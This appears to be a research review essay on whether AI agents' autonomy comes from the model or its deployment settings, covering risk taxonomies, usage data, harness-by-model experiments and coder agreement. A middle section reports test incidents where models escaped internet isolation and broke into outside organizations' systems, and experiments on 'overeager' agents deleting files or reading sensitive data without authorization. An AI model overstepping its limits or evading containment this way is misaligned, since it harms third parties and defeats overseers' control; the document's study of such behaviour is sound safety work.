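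Any single score of 3 puts an agent in the top tier, so one doubtful score can decide an agent's tier. In ARC's illustrations, an agent that executes purchases and payments scores 1 for action authority, a score that is reserved for read-only or advisory systems. Under the rubric, "full transaction execution authority" scores 3, which would have moved the agent from the middle tier to the top.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) has two five-level scales, but both mainly describe the deployment. Autonomy covers how people and the agent share control and review, and agency covers how far the agent's actions reach. The paper usefully distinguishes approval from reversibility, because a person's approval doesn't make a deletion easier to undo.

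*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) comes nearer to separating the two variables. The researchers had a language model write 8,356 risk scenarios for 2,078 computer-based job tasks and label each scenario in several ways. One label gives the layer where the risk arises: capability, human interaction or systemic impact. Another gives the deployment mode, which is augmentation if the agent supports a worker and automation if it does the task without one.

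The layer and the mode carry different information. Most operational failures (83%) and financial losses (91%) arose under automation, but 71% of the operational failures were in the capability layer, compared with 35% of the financial losses. The labels would probably also distinguish the two products in the running example. The coding agent's deletion looks like a case of automation in the capability layer, while a programmer pasting in the chat assistant's faulty command looks like a case of augmentation in the human interaction layer.

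Their capability layer differs from C, however, because it includes the agent's goals and environment, so an outdated database could count as a capability risk. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that capability in these systems is not a property of the model alone. The deployment label has only two values, so it can't describe an agent that needs approval only for deletions.

The percentages may also partly reflect a language model's assumptions, because the same model wrote the scenarios and assigned the labels. Forty-five workers rated a sample of 450 scenarios and found them plausible, at 4.03 out of 5 on average, but they did not rate whether the layer and mode were correct. La Malfa and colleagues warn that the figures describe their collection of scenarios, not how often these risks occur at work.

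The framework from Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil is the closest match to C and P. It rates capability from C1 to C5 and allowed autonomy from A1 to A5. One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is rated C4 because it can plan and carry out the whole job. But it runs at A3, where a person supervises and approves consequential actions, because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data. The company could reduce it to A2, where it would only give advice, and would not need to repeat the capability assessment.

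Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 but runs at A2, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is in the well.

In this framework, a system's capability level sets the highest autonomy level it can have. This cap is meant to keep systems from being allowed to do more than they can do competently, but the levels are too coarse to guarantee that. A coding agent at C4 could be good at planning open-ended work and still misjudge which customers are "old". Zheng and colleagues also rate the combined system, so the drilling-data system gets C4 although each of its component agents is at C3. Someone could therefore change the rating by rearranging the agents without changing any model, which is a good reason to record the harness next to the rating.

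### A record for the coding agent

An entry for the deletion risk could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Writes valid database commands. Success rate at selecting the right records, with the model version, harness and test date | Model developer, with further tests by the software company on copies of its own data |
| Permission | Any command the credentials allow, without approval. No technical limit on deletions | Software company |
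| Interaction | Permission beyond competence for ambiguous deletion requests. A better model or a reviewer would reduce the risk, but the reductions don't add up. Retest the sandbox when the model changes | Software company, using information from the developer |

### Double counting, cost and responsibility

If a company lists the deletion risk once under the model and again under the deployment, anyone who adds up the entries will count one accident twice. Giving each risk a single entry, with model and deployment as fields that describe it, avoids this. Estimates of the benefit of safeguards should also compare whole combinations of model and settings, because adding the separate benefits gave 37 prevented deletions when only 20 were possible.

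Duplication matters less in a scheme like ARC, which records autonomy twice but lets the highest score decide the tier. ARC also averages the twelve scores, but the average never changes the tier, because an average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2, which already puts the agent in the middle tier.

Recording both model capability and deployment configuration takes longer than recording one, although reusing assessments can save some of that time. A company with five models and 20 configurations would need 100 assessments to test every combination, but only 25 if it assessed each model and each configuration once. Separate assessments can replace combined ones only if the effects of the model and the configuration are nearly independent. A sensible compromise would be to test combinations only for actions that could do serious or irreversible damage.

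La Malfa and colleagues' usability study gives some evidence that a more detailed scheme need not be harder to use. Twenty-six workers each classified five risks with three taxonomies. They rated the new taxonomy, which has 15 categories, slightly easier to use than one with 12 (5.75 against 5.46 out of 7). With the MIT repository's seven domains, 52% of classifications went into one broad category, so the shorter list recorded less. But the workers chose a single category each time, and none had to establish what a model could do or look up its permissions. Many small companies couldn't test C properly, but they could still write "unknown", which would be a useful warning beside a long list of permissions.

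The more serious objection is that when two parties are responsible for a risk, each may leave it to the other. A single scale at least gives a clear rule. In *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the think tank interface, Soder, Smakman and colleagues propose shifting liability from users toward developers and other upstream companies as an agent's autonomy rises and users lose control. They base the proposal on British self-driving car law, which similarly shifts liability from the occupant to the manufacturer or software developer.

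The rule works well when the upstream company took away the user's control. In the running example, the software company gave up its own control by switching on automatic approval. If a court looked only at the agent's high autonomy level, it might shift liability toward a model developer that had no control over the setting. With separate fields, the court could see who chose the setting.

Even with separate fields, it is not obvious who should own the interaction note. The software company is the best candidate because it combines the model and the settings and can stop the agent. But it can keep the note up to date only if the developer tells it when the model changes.

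## Do settings or models determine how independently agents act?

The three views lead to different predictions. If autonomy is a property of the model, agents should act more independently when a developer releases a better model. If it is a property of the deployment, agents should act more independently when people relax the approval rules or watch less closely. If it is a property of both, each change should matter, and the effect of one should depend on the other.

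### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's February 2026 study used data from Claude Code, its own coding agent, and from its public API, the interface that other companies use to build products on Claude. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish. The API data was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably link their calls into sessions, so it examined each call separately.

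In Claude Code, the proxy for autonomy is turn duration, the time Claude works before it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and, like nearly every percentile below the 99th, has hardly changed. At the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, duration rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. This increase is the study's best-known result, but it concerns a tiny share of use.

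Users supervised Claude differently as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to beginners checking each action beforehand, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

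This is good evidence for the deployment view, because automatic approval is a setting and users choose it. But the comparison may partly reflect who keeps using the product. It covers people who signed up after September 19, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out on February 18 had averaged about five a day or more. Such heavy users may have wanted the agent to work alone from the start. Claude Code also required approval for each action by default, so some users may have disliked that setting all along and only changed it later.

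According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), that default no longer holds, and sessions now start in "auto mode" on every plan. In this mode, a classifier model reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those it judges unsafe. If Anthropic repeated the study today, a session without manual approvals would be much weaker evidence of a user's trust. The autonomy granted in this mode also depends on the classifier's decisions, so configuration alone no longer determines what the agent is allowed to do.

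On the API, a human was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may bring the harder tasks. The task therefore also affects how independently an agent acts, even with the same model and settings. Claude classified the calls, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, which would make both percentages too high. Customers may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it, which would make the percentages too low.

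Claude's tendency to stop and ask questions can support the view that the model determines how independently an agent acts. Claude Code stops to ask questions over twice as often on very complex tasks as on very simple ones, and on very complex tasks it stops more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic trains this habit by constructing ambiguous situations and reinforcing Claude's choice to pause instead of assuming what the user wants. But the habit is a propensity, not a capability, and it reduces the autonomy the model exercises. A more capable model could therefore work less independently because it has learned to ask. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude presents a plan for approval before it starts, may also affect how often it stops.

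The study covers one provider's models over a few months. Claude Code users overwhelmingly do software engineering, where people can test the results. The API sample overrepresents agents that make many calls, and Anthropic can't tell whether a call belongs to a live product or a test.

### Does smooth growth rule out capability?

Anthropic observes that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. It argues that if autonomy depended only on capability, each release should have produced a sharp jump. It infers that other factors contributed, including growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements.

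The conclusion is plausible, but smooth growth is weak evidence for it. Users may take weeks to switch to a new model or find out what it can do, so a sudden gain in capability could have a gradual effect. Frequent releases with modest improvements would also produce a fairly smooth curve. Going from 25 to 45 minutes in a little over three months is a doubling about every four months, close to the 3.6-month doubling time METR reports for time horizons. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it means growth in capability could have produced a curve like this one.

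Several other things changed at the same time:

- *The users changed.* Claude Code's user base was growing quickly, and it doubled between January and mid-February. New users tend to give Claude less freedom, which shortens turns. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reports that the proportion of GitHub projects where coding agents are active has more than doubled from its level in late 2025.
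- *The product changed.* Anthropic improves Claude Code daily. Subagents, which are additional copies of Claude working in parallel, get more done in the same time and so shorten turns.
- *The tasks may have become harder.* People may have attempted more ambitious projects as they gained experience, which lengthens turns.

Anthropic says it can measure only the net result of these changes. Turn duration is also a poor test of whether capability matters, because a more capable model can take on longer jobs but may finish a given job sooner.

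The decline after mid-January is better evidence against a pure capability explanation. The longest turns became somewhat shorter, although there is no reason to think the models had become less capable. Anthropic suggests the new users had different habits, and that people returning from the holidays replaced hobby projects with more tightly defined work. If so, changes in users and tasks reduced exercised autonomy. Faster models could also have shortened turns. Anthropic mentions a mode for Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as fast as usual.

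Figures from Anthropic's staff better fit the view that models determine how independently agents act. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better work presumably needs fewer corrections. But the staff also had five months to learn the tool, and the product was improving.

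Usage data can't separate the effects of models and settings well because people choose settings partly in response to the model. Suppose a developer releases a more reliable model, and a programmer switches on automatic approval after noticing that the model's commands are nearly always right. The better model has increased exercised autonomy by leading her to change a setting. An analyst who compared sessions with and without automatic approval would attribute the whole increase to the setting.

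Anthropic also claims that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. It contrasts METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with a 99.9th percentile turn of about 42 minutes. But METR's figure is how long the work would take a human, while Anthropic's is how long the model ran. If Claude could do five hours of human work in 20 minutes, a 42-minute turn might contain more than ten hours of human work.

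The conditions also differ. METR's tasks involve no human interaction and no real consequences, whereas a turn in Claude Code ends whenever Claude asks a question, even if work resumes a minute later. Anthropic cautions that the two measures are not directly comparable. Models may well have a lot of unused capability, but the gap between five hours and 42 minutes doesn't show how much.

### When settings did not hold

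Turn durations and approval rates measure ordinary use, in which the settings mostly work. Two disclosures from the summer of 2026 describe agents that acted far beyond what their developers intended.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during internal cybersecurity tests in July, OpenAI's models circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The models were running with reduced safeguards, but no person had directed them to do this.

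After OpenAI's first announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to the systems of a total of three organizations. Anthropic stated in its instructions that the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner.

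OpenAI's models got past a barrier, so its settings were a poor guide to what the models would do. This is the strongest point for the model view, since a less capable model would probably not have got past it. In Anthropic's tests, by contrast, the barrier was missing. An assessor who relied on the written configuration would have recorded "no internet access" and been wrong before the models did anything. Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The company has an interest in that reading, but its account of the missing barrier supports it.

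The model still made a difference in Anthropic's incidents. The oldest of the three models recognized that it had reached real systems and continued its attack. Another suspected that it was on the real internet but reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. The newest stopped once it concluded that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic cautions that this wasn't a controlled comparison, and the models were working on different tasks. The pattern fits the idea that a missing control gives a model the opportunity and the model's propensities affect how far it goes.

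Both companies responded by changing the models and their surroundings. OpenAI is setting stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's life, isolating its test environments further and spending more on monitoring. Anthropic plans tighter controls on test environments and more training on the behavior that fell short. These responses would make little sense unless autonomy depended on both the model and its surroundings.

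The incidents are weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would exceed its settings, because the models in these tests were asked to break into computer systems and ran without some of the safeguards in released products.

In October, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission is still assessing their replies. Formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

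It isn't clear that the AI Act covers both companies' incidents, because they occurred during tests and the Act exempts research. Lawyers have contested the Act's reach for this reason, as Constantin (2026) noted in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A taxonomy could have the same gap if it covered only released models and customers' deployments. It would have nowhere to record a test environment, which is a configuration with its own tools and permissions but exists before release and is not chosen by a customer.

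### Experiments that cross models with harnesses

To separate the effects, researchers can run each of several models in each of several configurations on the same tasks. They can then fit an equation like this one:

ln(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the share of runs in which configuration i with model j shows the behavior the researchers are counting, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds. The overall level is μ, the configuration's effect is αᵢ, and the model's effect is βⱼ. The interaction, γᵢⱼ, is what a particular pairing adds beyond the two separate effects. The deployment view predicts large differences in α, the model view predicts large differences in β, and the third view predicts both, along with a sizable γ.

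A research group ran two experiments of this kind with coding agents in 2026. They counted "overeager" actions, in which an agent given a harmless request changes files or reads sensitive data without the user's authorization. For example, an agent asked to tidy a folder might also delete the only copy of the company's passwords. Overeager actions are only one part of exercised autonomy, but they are important because they show whether an agent acts or asks when the limits of its task are unclear.

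Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, used 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Three models ran in all four harnesses, with these rates of overeager behavior:

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |

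Changing only the harness moved Sonnet 4.6's rate by 26.6 percentage points, while the largest difference between models in one harness was 15.9 points. Qu and colleagues attribute the low rates in OpenHands to its practice of asking before it continues. OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks than the other harnesses did, so doing less work does not explain its low rates. The models' ranking also depends on the harness. Sonnet 4.6 has the highest rate of the three models in Claude Code and the lowest in Codex CLI, so a test in one harness would have given the wrong ranking for the other.

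In the second experiment, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran every pairing of four harnesses and five models 500 times. Agents were overeager in 19.5% of the 10,000 runs. The harness accounted for 56.1% of the variation in that rate between pairs, the model for 20.8%, and the interaction between harness and model for 23.1%. On its face, this is the best evidence yet for the deployment view.

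But the result depends heavily on OpenHands, which had an average rate of 36.2%. Without it, the harness averages range from 11.2% to 16.1% and the model averages from 5.5% to 20.3%, so the choice of model mattered more among the other three harnesses. In the first experiment, the same check shows that the choice of harness still mattered slightly more, with a spread of 8.9 points across harnesses and 5.0 across models.

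OpenHands also went from the lowest rate of overeager behavior in the first experiment to the highest in the second. With Sonnet 4.6, its rate rose from 1.1% to 42.8%, while Claude Code's rate with the same model fell from 27.7% to 19.6%. The second experiment used different scenarios, added pressure such as false urgency, and counted any run that left files added or deleted beyond what the task called for. It also steered each pairing of harness and model toward the situations most likely to elicit overeager behavior, so the pairings did not all face the same test. Qu and colleagues caution that their figures show how often they could elicit this behavior, not how often it occurs naturally. Both experiments suggest that harnesses can matter a great deal, but they don't give a stable ranking.

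Other 2026 experiments measure performance instead of autonomy, and their results differ on whether the model or the harness matters more. The earlier *Model or Scaffold?* comparison attributed most of the variance in coding ability to the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) also used coding tasks, but found that the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance as the model. *DeltaScience* (2026) tested agents on scientific problems and found that changing one model's harness raised the score by 11.0 points out of 100, while changing the model raised it by 5.1 to 6.0.

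These results don't necessarily conflict. A researcher who tests similar models in very different harnesses will find that harnesses matter most, and one who tests very different models in similar harnesses will find that models do. The result also depends on modeling assumptions, so there is no unique way to divide the variance, according to *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026). A figure like 56% therefore describes the harnesses and models in one experiment and may not apply to others.

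*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) comes closer to the question of permissions because it tests whether agents follow banking conduct rules. It ran four models in five harnesses. The harness had a significant effect on two models, a marginal effect on one and no detectable effect on the fourth. One model was the most compliant when a reviewer checked its work (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to search for the policy (82.1%). The evidence that harnesses affect models differently fell just short of statistical significance, so the experiment supports the third view only tentatively.

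### The experiment still to do

In these experiments, changing the harness usually changes many things at once, including the instructions, the tools and the rules for stopping. To isolate the effect of automatic approval, an assessor needs to vary only that setting.

Qu and colleagues tested one element of the configuration on its own, a passage in the prompt stating what the user had authorized. In 76 hand-picked scenarios in Claude Code, removing it raised the rate of overeager behavior by 11.9 to 17.2 points, depending on the model. Across the larger set of 500 scenarios, where they also varied other features, two models showed differences of only about three points, which could be chance. A clear statement of limits may help a lot in some situations but hardly at all in most.

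A similar experiment on approval rules would keep the harness, tools and tasks the same and test each of several models under perhaps three rules: approval for every action, approval for irreversible actions only, and no approval. *MedicalHarness* (2026) lists other things to hold fixed, including the exact model version, the time limit and how much text the model can take in. It also separates real differences from the variation between repeated runs of the same pair.

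The researchers would count how many consequential actions each agent took without a human decision, how often it stopped to ask, and how often it went beyond its task. They would also need to record whether the model initiated each step, the prompt requested it, or the surrounding system performed it, a distinction that *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) makes. Otherwise, a harness that runs tests automatically could make its model look more independent than it is.

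An experiment would need real people to approve the agents' commands, because people may read commands from an unfamiliar model carefully but approve those from a model they trust with little scrutiny. Randomly assigning participants to models and approval rules would avoid the problem in Anthropic's data, where users chose their own settings.

Claude Code's change of default may offer an easier test. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, auto mode was already the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans before Anthropic extended it to every plan. Anthropic could compare changes in turn length and interruptions on the plans that switched later with changes over the same period on the plans that had already switched. If both groups were using the same models, the difference would give a rough estimate of the default's effect. Repeating the comparison for each model would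 show whether the software company in the running example needs to reconsider automatic approval every time its provider updates the model.

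## Do people classify autonomy consistently?

If one assessor files the coding agent's deletion risk under the model and another files it under the deployment, the entry depends on who wrote it. Nobody could compare or count such entries with much confidence. Researchers check for this problem by measuring inter-coder agreement, which is how often people choose the same category when they classify the same items independently.

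### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two coders agree. But some of that agreement is luck, since two people choosing between two categories by flipping coins would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the agreement the researchers observe. Pₑ is the agreement they would expect if each coder used the categories just as often but assigned them to items at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

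Suppose two assessors each sort the same 100 risks:

| | B says "model" | B says "deployment" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says "model" | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| A says "deployment" | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The assessors agree on 40 + 30 = 70 of the 100 risks, so Pₒ is 0.70. Assessor A says "model" 60% of the time and B says it 50% of the time, so by chance both would say it for 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 of the risks. Both would say "deployment" for 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. Pₑ is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. This means their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect. Under a common rule of thumb, that is "fair" agreement, which ranks below "moderate", "substantial" and "almost perfect".

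Kappa also depends on how often the assessors use each category. If both had said "deployment" for 80 of the risks and still agreed on 70, chance agreement would be 0.68 and kappa would be only 0.06. With 100 risks, the 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 0.40 runs from roughly 0.22 to 0.58.

### CSET's experiment

*Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) reports an experiment by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET had worked with the OECD and the US Department of Homeland Security on four frameworks for classifying AI systems, and tested whether ordinary people could use them. It recruited 361 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and they made 1,831 classifications.

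Each person used one framework to classify three to five real systems from descriptions a few sentences long. The systems included a missile defense system, a credit scorer and a program that finds icebergs in satellite images. The survey took just under 11 minutes on average.

Frameworks A, B and C asked only about a system's autonomy and its impact. They differed mainly in how they named the levels of autonomy:

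- Framework A used "high", "medium", "low" and "none".
- Framework B used "significant", "some" and "minimal".
- Framework C used "action", "decision" and "perception".

Framework D was an early version of the OECD's framework. It had nine dimensions and the same four autonomy labels as Framework A.

CSET counted a classification as consistent if at least 65% of respondents chose the same level, and as accurate if at least 65% chose the level that experts had chosen. It didn't calculate kappa. The 65% threshold is fairly lenient. If 65% of respondents chose one level and the rest split evenly between two others, two respondents picked at random would agree only about 48% of the time.

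Even so, few autonomy classifications met the standard for consistency. With Framework C, the best-performing of the three shorter frameworks, respondents classified impact consistently for five of eight systems but autonomy for only two. Individual respondents matched the experts on 73% of their impact classifications and 48% of their autonomy classifications. Random guessing among the three levels would have matched 33%.

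With Framework D, respondents agreed on the autonomy level of only one of the seven systems, Caster, which predicts harmful drug interactions for scientists to evaluate. Most respondents (76%) gave it medium autonomy, but the experts gave it low autonomy. Aiken treats accuracy, or agreement with the experts, as a weaker measure than consistency, because the experts sometimes disagreed among themselves and didn't know everything about the systems either.

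When CSET lowered the threshold for consistency to agreement among more than half the respondents, the share of systems with a consistent autonomy level more than doubled for Frameworks B and C and tripled for Framework D. A majority often agreed, but a large minority read the same few sentences differently.

Respondents who said they were familiar with AI were no more accurate than the others. CSET also recruited 11 US government personnel, who reached consistent classifications for 57% of impact levels and 29% of autonomy levels. This group is too small to support a firm conclusion, but the gap between impact and autonomy is about the same as in the main sample.

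### Why descriptive labels and a rubric helped

Framework C's labels name the last step that a system completes without a person. A system with perception autonomy flags information, and a person evaluates it, decides and acts. One with decision autonomy produces a prediction or recommendation, and a person acts on it. One with action autonomy also carries out the action. People choosing among these labels can look for that last step in the system's description. But to rate a system's autonomy as "medium", they have to imagine a range of AI systems and guess where it falls, and two people may imagine very different ranges.

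The chat assistant in the running example would have decision autonomy, because it writes a command and a programmer decides whether to run it. The coding agent would have action autonomy. The labels would be harder to apply if the company required approval for every command. The agent would still execute the commands, but action autonomy requires doing so without human involvement. "Decision" would fit better, even though the person might only click once to approve a command.

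The evidence that the labels made the difference is weak. Framework C also had shorter definitions than Framework A and no "none" level. Framework B shared both features but had vague labels, and its users were nearly as consistent about autonomy as Framework C's. Aiken suggests that the shorter text and the missing "none" level helped. OECD's *Testing frameworks for the classification of AI systems*, a short account of the same experiment, reports only "some evidence" for descriptive levels.

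The rubric was a grid with a sentence describing each combination of autonomy level and impact level. It probably helped because respondents could check the levels while choosing instead of relying on memory. But CSET compared results with and without the rubric only for Framework A, and the benefit may not have extended to autonomy. For the eight systems that only Framework A covered, the rubric raised the number of consistent and accurate impact levels from three to five, but Aiken lists no autonomy level that was both, with or without the rubric.

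### Two studies with high agreement

Two studies from 2026 report far better agreement about autonomy. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used two public databases to collect 695 incidents in which an AI agent failed the people using or encountering it. They coded autonomy as low if the user was involved at each contribution the agent made, and as high if the agent took the lead and the user only delegated the task, approved proposals or observed the results. Two researchers independently coded 139 of the incidents and reached a kappa of 0.95. If those incidents had the same mix as the whole collection (65% low, 35% high), the researchers disagreed on about three.

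Wang and colleagues gave up detail to get that agreement. They would have liked to record approval requirements, background execution and the scope of an agent's actions, but incident reports rarely describe these consistently enough, so they settled for two broad bands. The coding agent would probably be in the high band whether approval was automatic or a person had to approve deletions, so the bands would miss the setting that matters most in the running example.

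The two coders had also written the codebook, and they had revised its categories in more than 16 rounds before testing their agreement. By then they may have shared assumptions that an outsider wouldn't. One of their examples of a low-autonomy failure is an Amazon Alexa that recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to the husband's employee without the couple noticing. Someone who had only the written definition might well call that high autonomy, since the couple didn't know the device was doing anything. A high kappa shows that the coders applied the categories in the same way, but other readers might still reject their classifications.

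Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, coded something quite different. They asked 448 developers at Microsoft, in open-ended questions, where they did and didn't want AI in their work. They then sorted 1,535 answers onto a five-level scale:

| Level | What the developer accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | No AI involvement |
| 2 | AI suggests, and the developer decides and does the work |
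| 3 | AI does the work, but it takes effect only after the developer approves it |
| 4 | AI decides and acts, and the developer may veto |
| 5 | AI decides and acts with minimal human involvement |

Three language models from different companies coded every answer using a fixed series of tests. They checked first for language refusing AI, then for language limiting it to suggestions, then for a demand for approval, and so on up the scale, stopping at the first match. Each answer received the majority label. To check the result, two researchers recoded the answers of 67 developers. One of them had not helped develop the tests, which makes this a better check than if both had. Agreement among the two researchers and the models' majority label was 0.93 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two coders.

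The two researchers alone reached a kappa of 0.94, but this is a different statistic from the 0.95 for the incidents. Choudhuri and colleagues used quadratic weights, under which a disagreement counts in proportion to the square of its size. Confusing level 3 with level 4 therefore counts one-sixteenth as much as confusing level 1 with level 5. If two coders used all five levels equally often, they could differ by one level on 24% of the answers and still get a weighted kappa of 0.94. Partial credit makes sense for an ordered scale, but the difference between levels 3 and 4 is whether a person must approve the work before it takes effect. The software company changed this when it switched on automatic approval.

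### Definitions, coders or material?

The three studies differ in almost every respect, which makes it hard to say why agreement was so much higher in the later two.

| | CSET, Aiken | Wang and colleagues | Choudhuri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders | Members of the public, in a survey of about 11 minutes | Two authors of the codebook | Two researchers and three language models |
| Material | Short descriptions of working systems | Reports of failures | Developers' own statements |
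| Question about autonomy | Which of three or four levels fits the system? | Was the user involved at each step? | What is the most the developer would accept? |
| Agreement | At best, two of eight systems passed the 65% threshold | Kappa 0.95 | Alpha 0.93 |

One explanation is that the later studies defined autonomy by something a coder can observe. The best support comes from comparisons within a study, where the coders and material stay the same and only the question changes. CSET's respondents agreed more about impact than about autonomy after reading the same descriptions. Wang and colleagues got agreement of 0.95 on whether the user was involved, but 0.74 on whether an agent's behavior had drifted over time, which coders have to infer from a longer history. These comparisons show that the question affects agreement. But impact isn't obviously easier to observe than autonomy, so CSET's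 result doesn't show that observability explains the difference. Its respondents may have agreed more about impact because it is a more familiar idea.

Training is just as plausible an explanation. The researchers in the later studies worked with their categories for weeks or months, while CSET's respondents had minutes. The results from CSET's government personnel don't show which explanation is right, because this group knew more about policy than the public but had no more practice with the frameworks.

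The material being classified probably affects consistency too. A news report about an agent that deleted someone's files usually mentions what the person was doing at the time. CSET's descriptions sometimes left out how people used the system, and Aiken found that classifications varied more when a description lacked a specific use. The developers' statements were easier still in one way, because a coder who reads that a person wants "mandatory human post-review" only has to recognize a demand for approval. The high alpha shows that people can read such statements consistently, but not that they could agree on how autonomous an actual agent is.

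No study has varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed. An easy first test would be to give CSET's descriptions to a new group of untrained people and ask them whether a person is involved at each step. If they agreed much more often than CSET's respondents did, the higher agreement would be mostly due to the definition.

The safest reading is that small teams can classify the *level* of autonomy reliably when they define it narrowly, practice, and have material that contains the information they need. An organization that asks busy managers to rate autonomy as high, medium or low should expect results closer to CSET's.

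### Variation that training does not remove

Better definitions seem unable to make even experienced teams fully consistent. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) draws on seven years of cataloging cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. CSET's taxonomy of harms, one of several that different groups have applied to the database's incidents, went through repeated revisions of its definitions, examples and procedures, partly to make annotators more consistent. The paper concludes that such work can reduce variation between annotators but not remove it, in part because people bring different cultural and personal experiences to the task. It gives no agreement figures, and its conclusion concerns harm rather than autonomy. Harm may be harder to classify consistently, since people disagree about whether some intangible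 harms occurred at all.

Two other problems they describe apply more directly to autonomy. Public reports often omit technical facts, including how the system around the model was configured. Saying that an AI system caused a harm also means that the harm would not have happened otherwise, which may be impossible to establish afterwards. The placement tests for model and deployment risks have the same difficulty, because they depend on what would have happened with a different model or different settings. If a report doesn't mention the approval rules, two careful coders have to guess and may reach different answers.

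### Rules for overlapping categories

Many codebooks include a rule for items that fit more than one category, to raise agreement between coders. These rules make coders' choices more uniform, but they can also hide that the coders were unsure.

*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) shows how a classification rule can go wrong. Calboreanu sorted 51 errors in the instruction files of a multi-agent AI system into seven categories, such as outdated version numbers and misleading text. When an error fitted two categories, he chose the one that matched the "trigger of detection", the audit checklist item that had led to its discovery.

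To test the categories, four language models independently coded 18 of the errors, and their most common label for each error served as the second coder's. Kappa was 0.80 for category and 0.46 for severity. With so few errors, the intervals are very wide, from 0.56 to 1.00 for category and from 0.01 to 0.81 for severity. The models disagreed with Calboreanu about the category of three errors, and each time they chose "misleading text" where Calboreanu had chosen something else. A better definition of "misleading text" might therefore remove most of the disagreements about category.

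The rule itself may have caused some of the trouble. It depends on which check found each error, but the models received only a description of the error and the files involved. A similar rule for autonomy would put the deletion risk under the model if a capability test had revealed it, and under the deployment if a permissions review had. Coders who knew the history could agree perfectly, but the category would record how the risk was found rather than where it came from.

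In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) use a rule that gives coders less guidance. They collected 2,863 risks from the documentation developers publish with their models and had GPT-4o sort each one into a layer: capability, human interaction or systemic impact. If a risk seemed to fit two layers, such as capability and human interaction, GPT-4o had to "select the most appropriate single category", but the rule gave no criterion for choosing. GPT-4o classified each risk three times, and Rao and colleagues kept only labels that appeared at least twice. This makes the catalog more stable, but readers can't tell which risks got the same label all three times and which got it only twice.

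Their results varied with how they checked the labels. When they compared GPT-4o's labels with a manually annotated sample of 50 risks, 84% matched. When they later reviewed the labels in the whole catalog, they found less than 1% misclassified. Part of the improvement may come from cleaning up the catalog, but reviewing a proposed label is also easier than choosing one. Many risks have two defensible labels, and a reviewer will accept either, whereas two people working independently may choose different ones.

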